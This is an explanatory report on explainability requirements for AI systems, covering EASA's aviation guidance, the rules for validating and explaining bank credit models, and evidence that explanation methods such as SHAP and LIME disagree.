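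EASA suggests dividing a system's operating conditions into small cells and checking that the data cover them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls proving complete coverage a significant engineering hurdle. If the diversion assistant had six inputs, each divided into ten ranges, there would be a million cells. With twelve inputs there would be a trillion, and a million flight records could cover at most one cell in a million. Coverage is a learning-assurance requirement, but the monitor in EXP-05 also depends on it, because the assistant can't warn crews about conditions outside its data unless its makers know which conditions the data cover.

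EASA addresses concerns about effort by matching the evidence it expects to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. That could save an engineering office a lot of work, but it would help less with a cockpit assistant, because a crew that needs one is unlikely to have time to check every recommendation fully.

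EASA warns that explanations can overload crews. Detailed ones take mental effort to process and can slow people down in an emergency, while very short ones may leave them confused. EASA tells designers to find a balance and lets users adjust the detail where possible. This seems sensible, but a pilot who chose a brief display for a routine flight might need more information during an unusual failure, so certifiers would have to test the settings that crews actually use.

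Pilots' representatives want firmer limits. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA points out in the same article that its proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and bans them from learning during operation. These measures don't resolve the disagreement, because EASA's Level 2 allows a system to make and carry out decisions under a pilot's oversight.

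The association wants systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure, which does not require the pilot to study the model during a flight. Its demand for transparency therefore need not conflict with the reaction of the Zurich doctors, who didn't want to know how their model calculated a score. The doctors were reacting to a screen they would have to use, while the association was commenting on rules for a whole industry.

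Making a system easier to investigate can also create a problem for pilots, because EXP-09 may require recordings of their voices and actions. The association wants the data pilots generate protected from punitive and commercial use. EASA limits its accident-investigation guidance to official safety inquiries, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. This partly addresses the concern about punishment, but the concern about commercial use remains because manufacturers would also receive data from everyday flights.

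### No approvals so far

EASA does not appear to have approved any machine-learning system under these criteria. Its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities describes AI that companies are exploring for cockpits and air traffic control, and lists guidance, proposals and research but no approved product. At a conference in Cologne that month, the agency also showcased ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries, though being chosen did not certify them. Ryan reports that one of the ten was Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, much like the diversion assistant. Kairós says that the system's reasoning is traceable and that the pilot still makes the decisions.

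In the undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois suggested that the first applications might arrive within 12 months, starting with alerts for aircraft at risk of overrunning a runway, then traffic detection. More independent systems could take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

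If traffic detection is among the first systems approved, its approval will test only part of the scheme. EASA gives a traffic-detection display as an example of Level 1A, where the crew needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit rules require. Certifiers would learn whether companies can meet the development objectives, but they would need a system like the diversion assistant to find out whether the crew objectives work.

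## Credit models in banks: what validators, managers and applicants require

American banks have no list comparable to EASA's 19 objectives, which an aircraft company can read before it builds anything. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on checking models with a text that sets no enforceable standards. Some other countries use stricter wording, but most rules still do not specify what counts as a good enough explanation.

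Applicants have no say in how a bank designs its credit model, although the law often gives them a right to know why the bank refused them.

### Five types of explanation for one mortgage model

Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on their mortgages, then tried to explain it. Two of them, Jung and Bracke, described the work on the Bank of England's staff blog. The data covered 6 million UK mortgages. They sorted the questions people might ask about the model into five types:

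| Question | Who is likely to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What drove the result in this case? | Customer | The high price of this person's house |
| 2. What drives the model's results in general? | Manager | The age of the mortgage matters most |
| 3. How does it differ from a simpler model? | Manager replacing older software | The main drivers are similar, but the interest rate differs in importance |
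| 4. How does it work inside? | Manager or regulator | How the predicted risk moves as the interest rate changes |
| 5. How will it behave in new conditions? | Anyone who will rely on it in future | What it predicts if interest rates reach 10% |

The fifth question, how the model behaves on data unlike its training data, is the hardest to answer. If the training data contain no interest rates near 10%, a simple linear model still gives a predictable answer because it extends the same straight line. The machine-learning model doesn't, so somebody has to test it on such cases. Bracke and colleagues ran simulations with unfamiliar data and still warned that notable uncertainties remained.

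The blog post doesn't list a bank's own validators separately. They probably need the last two types most, because they have to judge when the bank can rely on the model.

Bracke and colleagues explained the model as a whole by averaging thousands of individual explanations, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose a large loan relative to the house price adds 6 percentage points to the predicted risk for first-time buyers and nothing for landlords. If the two groups are the same size, the manager's chart shows 3 points, which is wrong for everyone. The real explanations also varied significantly between groups of loans, so the researchers sorted them into clusters. A validator would want to see the clusters, but a manager could probably use the average after learning how much it hides.

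The comparison with a simpler model may be more useful to the manager. If both models rely on much the same features, the manager should ask what the bank gains from the complicated one. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, similarly suggested in slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) that simpler or more established techniques may be more appropriate where machine learning improves performance only a little.

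### What the American guidance asks of validators

For fifteen years, large US banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance allowed people other than independent validators to do some of the checking. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) quotes its statement that "some validation work may be most effectively done by model developers and users", and argues that validation should ideally begin during development.

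The replacement, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if badly managed models lead to unsafe practices or break the law. The guidance covers machine-learning credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

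According to the guidance, effective model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Users can contribute practical knowledge, and business managers may question the assumptions when the results are unexpected. Validators then assess the model's "conceptual soundness", which includes its design, assumptions and choice of data. They may need to examine the theory underlying some models, but the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others.

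Interpretability is therefore one option among several. A bank could compare a neural network's predictions with those of a simpler model without explaining any of them. That might be enough to show that the network predicts defaults well, but it might not reveal that the network had learned from zeros that staff at one branch entered whenever an applicant declined to state an income.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank might use an unvalidated credit model for three months, and only for small loans. Applicants refused by the model then would receive reasons that no independent reviewer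 had checked.

The guidance also warns that developers and validators may have misaligned incentives. Developers may get the credit when a model launches, while validators get little credit for approving it but much of the blame if it fails. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want the people who challenge a model to have enough expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. But they also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This gives banks flexibility in how they organise validation, but validators may find it hard to reject a model if they report to the manager who is waiting to launch it.

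It would help validators to write down early what an explanation must show, so that they can cite this criterion when the launch date is close. Validators who also help design the explanation may be reluctant to reject it later. They could avoid this by writing the test and leaving the design to the developers.

The 2026 change also removed one of the few explicit American references to explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 OCC handbook that required banks with hard-to-evaluate models to determine whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that handbook, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

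### Stricter wording, and more checks on opaque models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared the rules in five countries before the American change. Few of the rules mentioned explainability by name, but many of their requirements would be hard to meet without it.

| Country | What the rules expect |
|---|---|
| Canada (2023 draft) | Validators should ensure that the relevant people can understand the model |
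| Japan (2021) | If a supplier withholds information, validation may have to rely on the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates (2022) | The method should be clear to everyone involved, and a supplier's model that the bank does not fully understand is not fit for purpose |
| United Kingdom (2023) | The bank should understand the model's merits and limitations and communicate them to users |
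| United States (2011, since replaced) | Business staff should be able to question the assumptions if the results do not seem to make sense |

The Emirati rule on suppliers' models is the strictest of these. A bank there could not use a credit score from a company that kept its method secret, however well the score predicted defaults. Such a rule might be hard to apply in Britain. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The figure covers every kind of AI at financial firms, so the share for credit models could be quite different, and it depends on what each firm meant by "partial" understanding.

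Under most of the rules, banks should check riskier models more often and more thoroughly. The PRA expects higher risk from complex models that are difficult to explain in non-technical terms. A bank that uses such a model for an important decision therefore faces heavier scrutiny, much of which requires somebody to understand the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, since the rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

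Cickovic and Serafino (2026) warn in *Explainability in machine learning* that feature attribution charts rely on assumptions about the data that rarely hold. Inspecting a model more closely when nobody can interpret it seems reasonable, but it often means producing more of these charts.

The extra checks also depend on banks labelling their models correctly. The PRA found instances where a firm's list of models did not match its own policy, for example by classifying some machine-learning models as low complexity when the policy rates them all as at least medium. A mislabelled model may get a lighter review than the bank's rules require, and the validator may never learn that the model needed a better explanation.

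### Approving a model that nobody can fully explain

A manager may want to use an opaque model because it predicts defaults much better than a readable one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators should sometimes allow this. The improvement would have to be unambiguous and significant, and the gap in explainability limited. The developers might also have to show how much the model outperforms simpler ones under a variety of conditions.

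The bank would also need safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest frequent tests of whether results remain stable, continuous monitoring, more human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that automatically stop the model in extreme situations. The PRA suggests keeping an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. It warns that checking every six months may not be enough for a model that keeps adjusting to new data.

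These measures suit managers, who could truthfully tell the board when the model would stop and what would replace it, even if they couldn't explain a single prediction. But a circuit breaker reacts only to what it measures, and if a model wrongly refuses the same small group of applicants every month, its results may look stable.

Some banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses, and a model that underestimates risk can leave a bank with too little. The international rules known as Basel III therefore set an output floor. A bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, on which the capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. For these calculations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain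 kinds of lending, or giving them a stricter floor.

Suppose the standard method requires a bank to hold £100 million of capital. The bank can choose between a readable model and an opaque one, and its regulator is considering a floor of 85% of that amount for opaque models.

| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Capital according to the model | £80 million | £60 million |
| Capital with the usual 72.5% floor | £80 million | £72.5 million |
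| Capital if opaque models have an 85% floor | £80 million | £85 million |

The opaque model saves the bank £7.5 million under the usual floor but costs £5 million more than the readable model under the stricter one. If the bank chooses the opaque model anyway, the stricter floor leaves it with an extra £12.5 million to absorb losses from unnoticed errors. But a bank whose opaque model really is better pays for caution it may not need. The stricter floor also doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

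### Staff have to understand a model before they will use it

Approval does not guarantee that anyone will use a model. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI at banks, software suppliers, consultancies and similar firms. Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance and explained the order.

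The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. They saw a system that gave wrong answers or broke the rules as a liability, however clear its explanations were. Once a system met both conditions, ease of understanding was a "gateway to adoption", because it influenced whether people trusted the system, used it and could defend its results. Cost and speed mostly limited what was practical.

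A developer and project manager at a bank built a credit-scoring model using unusual features such as app logins and cash-machine use. The developer showed the business team SHAP plots, but the team did not understand them because it was used to regression coefficients, which give each feature one fixed weight. The developer then translated the plots by hand, describing each feature's relationship with the score as linear, inverse or complex. The bank adopted the model, and the developer said it had expanded the bank's credit card base by 40%.

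The translation seems to have helped the team accept the model, but the interview doesn't show how well they understood it. A manager learns little about what a feature does from the word "complex". More cards are also weak evidence of good lending, since borrowers can take years to default. The developer did say, however, that the bank had stayed within its acceptable level of risk.

Needs differed by role, according to the participants:

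- Technical staff could tolerate delays during development. One was happy to press a button in the evening and see the results in the morning.
- Operational staff needed quick answers. Customer service teams worked to strict time limits, and financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case.
- End users needed only a short reason, such as a balance that was too low. Developers and auditors who traced the decision back through the system needed technical detail.

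These comparisons are tentative. Only two participants had an internal regulatory role, so the interviews provide little evidence about how validators differ from engineers. Evite and colleagues did not interview applicants, and most of the institutions were European.

The rankings are also hard to interpret because compliance can require an explanation. One participant, who certified AI systems, said a bank would not get approval without explainability. Another said explanations were mostly for the regulator. Someone who ranked compliance first and ease of understanding fourth might therefore care a lot about explanations, but only those that satisfy the regulator. Others ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Evite and colleagues sensibly used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically.

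Some companies now use language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary sentences. One participant warned that such an explanation may have little to do with the input and needs constant manual checking. In the US, SR 26-2 covers the credit model that calculates the score, but its exclusion of generative AI seems to leave out the language model that explains the score to a loan officer. The bank would have to rely on its general risk controls for the language model.

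### Rejected models are hard to document

People in finance often say that a lack of explainability stops models from being approved. Two project managers at one bank told Evite and colleagues that European authorities do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, for decisions. Jung and Bracke write that some financial institutions have avoided machine learning in certain contexts because it is hard to explain. Evite and colleagues also cite earlier research in which organisations worried that complex models would take a long time to approve.

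None of these accounts identifies a credit model that a supervisor or validator delayed, restricted or rejected. Supervisors usually keep their reviews of individual banks confidential, and banks have little reason to publicize a failed project. Evite and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews may have missed abandoned projects. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that rejections are rare.

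Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate its regulatory capital for credit risk. This shows that European supervision has left some room for machine learning in one of the most tightly regulated uses. The two project managers may still be right, because they were talking about black boxes and some machine-learning models are readable.

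The Apple Card led to a public investigation after women appeared, in 2019, to receive lower credit limits than men in similar circumstances, even though gender was not one of the model's inputs. According to Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, New York's financial regulator concluded that the lender had not broken fair-lending law in the way people alleged. Differences between the spouses' credit reports fully accounted for the different treatment. Customers had publicly accused the lender before the regulator confirmed this lawful explanation. A manager deciding whether to approve a similar model might reasonably ask to see how the lender would explain different limits to a married couple.

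### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives customers a right to an explanation when a lender refuses them credit. Lenders must provide this explanation even if the guidance for validators doesn't require one. A separate law lets customers dispute errors in their credit reports.

Lenders can use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2023), said in a circular that a lender using a complex model could tick one of these reasons only if it accurately and specifically identified why the applicant had failed. A lender that refused someone because of where they shopped, for example, could not tick "insufficient income".

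The status of that advice has since changed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, an earlier circular on complex algorithms, as withdrawn in May 2025, and the law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the agency withdrew several items on the subject. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a new Circular 2026-03. The trade magazine may have confused it with Circular 2022-03, since the two have such similar numbers and content.

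The duty to give reasons comes from the law and its implementing rule, Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular does not remove it. The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants, and special lending programmes.

An accurate reason for a refusal may not help the applicant get the loan. In the earlier Shapley calculation, debt contributed more than income to the applicant's predicted risk of 0.60, so a refusal notice could fairly list debt first. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.25. If the applicant reduced their debt to a typical level, their risk would fall to about 0.30, and the bank would still refuse them.

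### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under European law, applicants come closer to learning what would have changed the result. In the EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from saying more. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

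In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had not given CK meaningful information or properly justified withholding it. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already done enough. When CK challenged this, a second court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data it had used
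- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

A validator could make much more use of that list than most applicants could. The second court asked the Court of Justice what the law required, and the Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

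The judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its system is too complicated. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

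The explanation must therefore be both faithful and intelligible. The judges did not say how to measure either quality, but a lender could write its own test, requiring that nine out of ten refused applicants who read the explanation can say which of their data the lender used and whether a particular change would have altered the result. A validator could then rerun the model with that change to check the second answer.

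The ruling concerns automated decisions. A bank whose loan officers make their own decisions may have a narrower duty, but it would need to show that they don't just follow the score.

### Who gets to see a trade secret?

The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did, cannot automatically refuse access. It must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled against an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. An authority can therefore examine the full formula while the applicant receives a short explanation.

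Lenders have some reason to worry that explanations reveal too much. Chen and Storchan, researchers at the bank JPMorgan, warn that people could reconstruct parts of a confidential model by collecting enough of its explanations. Their real-world example is the "5/24 rule" at Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, which generally refuses new credit cards to people who have opened five or more in the past 24 months. But applicants worked out that rule by comparing which applications the bank had accepted and refused, so withholding explanations would not have kept it secret.

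## When explanation methods contradict each other

A bank can run SHAP and LIME on the same rejected loan application and get two different lists of reasons. Its validators then have to decide which list to believe, and the reasons the applicant receives may depend on which method the bank used.

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division, published an experiment on how wrong such lists of reasons can be. Real data don't come with a correct list, so they generated data for which they knew the correct reasons.

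### Fifty features and a known ranking

Cickovic and Serafino created two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in the first and correlated, mostly weakly, in the second. Ignoring signs, the median correlation between two features in the second set was about 0.20, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. They consider this pattern typical of credit-risk data, in which some features, such as loan amount and monthly repayment, naturally rise together. In both data sets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the weights gave the true ranking of the features.

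The reviewers fitted four models to each data set: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model (like the forest, a combination of many decision trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the features with four explanation methods: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. The reviewers repeated the procedure 500 times.

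Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely each ranking matched the true one for the top ten features. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With independent features, every method scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero.

A ranking of ten features that put the most important one last and moved the others up a place would score 0.45. One that only swapped neighbours, first with second, third with fourth and so on, would still score 0.94, so the lower scores reflect more than a few near-ties. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true importance often ranked high.

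### Two Shapley values for one prediction

Correlation causes trouble partly because a Shapley value depends on the software's assumptions about the features it treats as unknown. Suppose a model outputs 10 times feature A and does not use feature B. Both features are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The output is 10 and the average output is 0, so the method divides the difference of 10 between A and B by averaging over the two possible orders, as it did for the loan applicant's income and debt.

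Once A is known, the output is 10 whatever B is. The two versions of the Shapley value differ when only B is known:

- The marginal version fills in A with values from the whole data set. These average 0, so the expected output is 0.
- The conditional version fills in A with values typical of cases where B equals 1. If the relationship between A and B is a straight line, these average 0.8, so the expected output is 8.

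| Order | Marginal: A adds | Marginal: B adds | Conditional: A adds | Conditional: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The marginal and conditional calculations are both correct, but they reliably agree only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is right usually makes little sense, because the methods start from different assumptions.

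Explanation methods can also disagree because features interact, according to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the output is 3 × C × D, where C and D are independent, C averages 0, and D is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both equal 1, the output is 3. A method that considers C alone gives it 0, because D's two values cancel out. A method that measures how much the output falls when C is removed gives it 3, and the Shapley value gives it 1.5. The paper proposes dividing the data into regions where the methods agree. Among cases where D is 1, the output is 3 × C, so all three methods give C the full 3.

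### Who needs which version

The marginal version shows which inputs a model uses, which engineers need to know when they debug it. Body mass index and weight, for example, tend to rise together, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that marginal values can show which of the two a model relies on. Refused applicants need the marginal version too. Improving B would not change their score, and a lender that gave B as a reason would be citing something its model never used.

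In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then worked down each ranking and replaced up to ten features with their average values. The predicted risk fell far more with the marginal ranking.

The conditional version instead measures how much knowing each feature helps us predict the output. This can be more useful to a scientist who is studying the world rather than one particular model. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use a few genes from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to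 genes the model had left out.

A validator may want both versions. Suppose B is the share of an applicant's neighbours who belong to an ethnic minority, and the bank has deliberately left it out of the model. The marginal value of 0 confirms that the model doesn't use B directly. The conditional value of 4 indicates that A may carry much of the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this possibility with redlining. The conditional value doesn't prove discrimination, since A may also be a good measure of the applicant's ability to repay. Chen and colleagues add that a simple check of correlations could reveal the same link.

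Each version also has a practical weakness. The marginal version runs the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a large loan with a tiny monthly repayment, and a complex model's output for these may be arbitrary. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that some of these artificial cases are well outside the training data. The conditional version avoids them but requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Fifty features have about 1.1 quadrillion possible subsets, and Cickovic and Serafino consider this version largely impractical for routine use.

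### An explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the world

Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the weights that had generated the data, not with what each model had learned. A model trained on correlated features may rely on the wrong ones, and a faithful explanation of that model would then get a low score.

If features A and B were nearly identical, a model that used 10 × A and one that used 5 × A + 5 × B would make almost the same predictions. Explaining each model by its marginal values would give 10 and 0 for the first and 5 and 5 for the second, and both explanations would be faithful. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines this problem in models whose predictions agree but whose SHAP attributions differ.

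In Chen and colleagues' formula for linear models, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The formula does not include correlation, so a linear regression with the right weights for standardised features would give the right marginal ranking even if the data were correlated. When SHAP scores badly in a test like the Bank's, the cause could be the explanation, the model's weights or the version of SHAP.

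The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these methods misreport what a model does. It is much stronger evidence against reading a SHAP chart as an explanation of why borrowers default, as a manager might easily do.

The linear design probably makes some things too easy for the methods, because real credit models often contain interactions and the experiment's data did not. But a real bank would know what its features mean, and could often recognise that two of them measure the same thing. The 500 repetitions show how much the results vary, which a bank with one data set would not see.

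### How data scientists chose an explanation

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because LIME and SHAP measure importance on different scales. They objected when the methods gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave opposite directions for a feature's effect. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

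In a separate study, 25 people, about half of them academics, compared explanations of a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants. Each person saw five pairs of charts, and in 68% of cases they judged that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed. Participants also said which chart they would rely on and why. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third concerned which chart better fitted their intuition, and 23% concerned the suitability of LIME and SHAP for data in tables. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a common form of SHAP, in 67% of the conflicts that involved it.

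Choosing between explanations by intuition favours plausible ones, which may not be faithful to the model. One participant noticed that a chart gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the model did depend on race, someone who preferred the more sensible-looking chart would miss the problem.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners who said they had encountered disagreements at work (12 of 14) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no method, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, and practice may have changed since 2022.

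### Intensive-care staff cared more about the alert

Clinicians in Australia were much less troubled by conflicting explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven intensive-care doctors and seven intensive-care nurses. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score.

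The interviews included two scenarios. In each, two explanation methods listed their three main reasons for the same correct alert. In one scenario, the first method's top reason was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign at all. In the other, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreements did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said explanations should prompt them to review the patient and consider the wider context. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

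Three participants wanted the system to avoid ambiguous reasons because these could cause confusion. A senior doctor said conflicting explanations were not a problem, since different evidence can support the same conclusion, but added that information out of context could be enough "to make me less certain".

The clinicians' tolerance is reasonable because either list leads someone to examine the patient, and the examination matters more than the list. A refused loan applicant gets no such examination, and the lender has to give its reasons in writing.

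However, Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, while staff on a ward don't yet know whether an alert is correct. They also showed the alerts on a desktop prototype and recorded opinions instead of measuring decisions. They judged the explanations by the vital sign that triggered the alarm, which is a fact about the patient and not the model. If a model had predicted low blood pressure from a fast pulse, an explanation that listed the pulse would be faithful to the model but would count as a mismatch.

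### What a validator can accept instead

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model, because one may not be informative enough. This could give validators more contradictions. Unless the bank decides beforehand what each method is for, its developers could present whichever chart looks best. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, to show readers the assumptions behind them. A validator could ask for the same information, starting with whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional.

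In the calculation above, A and B together get 10 in both versions, but with only two features they have to, because the shares must add up to 10. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, then at the card company Discover, proved a more general result in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). If the groups are independent of one another and the calculation treats each group as a single feature, the marginal and conditional versions agree, however strongly the features inside a group are correlated.

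Grouping can also reveal the importance of correlated features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that several such features may each miss the top ten in a list of single features even though their combined value belongs there. A bank might combine separate counts of mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late into one group called "late mortgage payments".

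Grouping features doesn't show which features within a group the model uses. A validator worried about postcodes would not want the bank to group postcode with income. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping, but acknowledge that defining the groups can become a research task in itself. Real features also rarely fall into completely independent groups.

A validator can also run structured input tests, changing the inputs and checking how the output changes. For example, raising input A by 1 raises the output by 10, and raising input B has no effect. Cickovic and Serafino suggest tests of this kind but leave the details for later work.

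In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools in two ways, using credit models trained on real American credit records. Each tool gave four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals. In the matching test, the researchers looked for another applicant with similar values for those four features. If the reasons are good, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the change test, they shifted the four features in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this with the effect of changing four random features, or the four most closely correlated with the ones the tool named.

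These were the average results for the more complex models:

| How the tool chose the four reasons | Matching applicants whom the model accepted | Change test: beat random features | Change test: beat correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, taking the features that raised the risk most | 4% | 100% of models | 100% of models |
| LIME | 28% | 56% of models | 56% of models |
| At random | 33% | – | – |

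SHAP identified features that mattered to the model, but LIME did little better than chance in the matching test. Even with the best tool, changing the four features reversed only 15% of refusals, partly because the models used hundreds of features.

Input tests can create impossible applicants, just as marginal Shapley values do. A tester who lowers the loan amount should also lower the monthly repayment. FinRegLab found that changing correlated features together was necessary to see their full effect on approvals.

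A bank could turn the change test into an acceptance criterion. For example, it could require that, in at least 95% of 1,000 refusals, improving the four stated reasons lowers the predicted risk more than improving four random features does. The validator should choose the percentage before seeing any results.

**Inherently interpretable models.** The model in the calculation needs no explanation method, because anyone can read that it multiplies A by 10 and ignores B. The validator and the developers can't disagree about which features it uses. But correlated features still cause a problem when the bank retrains the model. If A and B are nearly identical, next year's version might use 5 × A + 5 × B. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that marginal explanations can change in this way between models that fit the data equally well. A validator could see the change in the weights, but two similar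 applicants might still get different reasons a year apart.

### Attribution can still help find errors

An engineer can make good use of an imperfect ranking because they only need it to decide where to look, and a false lead wastes only an hour or so. If income seems unusually important for one branch's customers, the engineer can open the records and find the incomes wrongly recorded as zero.

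Disagreement between methods can help analysts decide where to look more closely. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations visually, notes that methods may disagree where features interact, data are scarce or the model is unstable. It recommends that analysts investigate these regions before accepting an explanation or acting on a prediction.

FinRegLab's results also support using attribution to investigate a model. The better tools largely agreed, and most of their remaining disagreements over complex models disappeared once the researchers grouped related features. This is compatible with the Bank's experiment, because FinRegLab tested whether the reasons fitted the model, not whether they matched the process that generated the data. Its models had been tested and revised less than a bank's would be, so the exact percentages may not apply to a bank's models.

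Attribution is much less useful for ruling errors out. Important features sometimes dropped out of the top ten in the Bank's experiment, so a feature's absence from a chart doesn't prove the model ignores it. A validator who needs to know whether a model uses postcodes should alter the postcode for several thousand applicants and check whether any predictions change.

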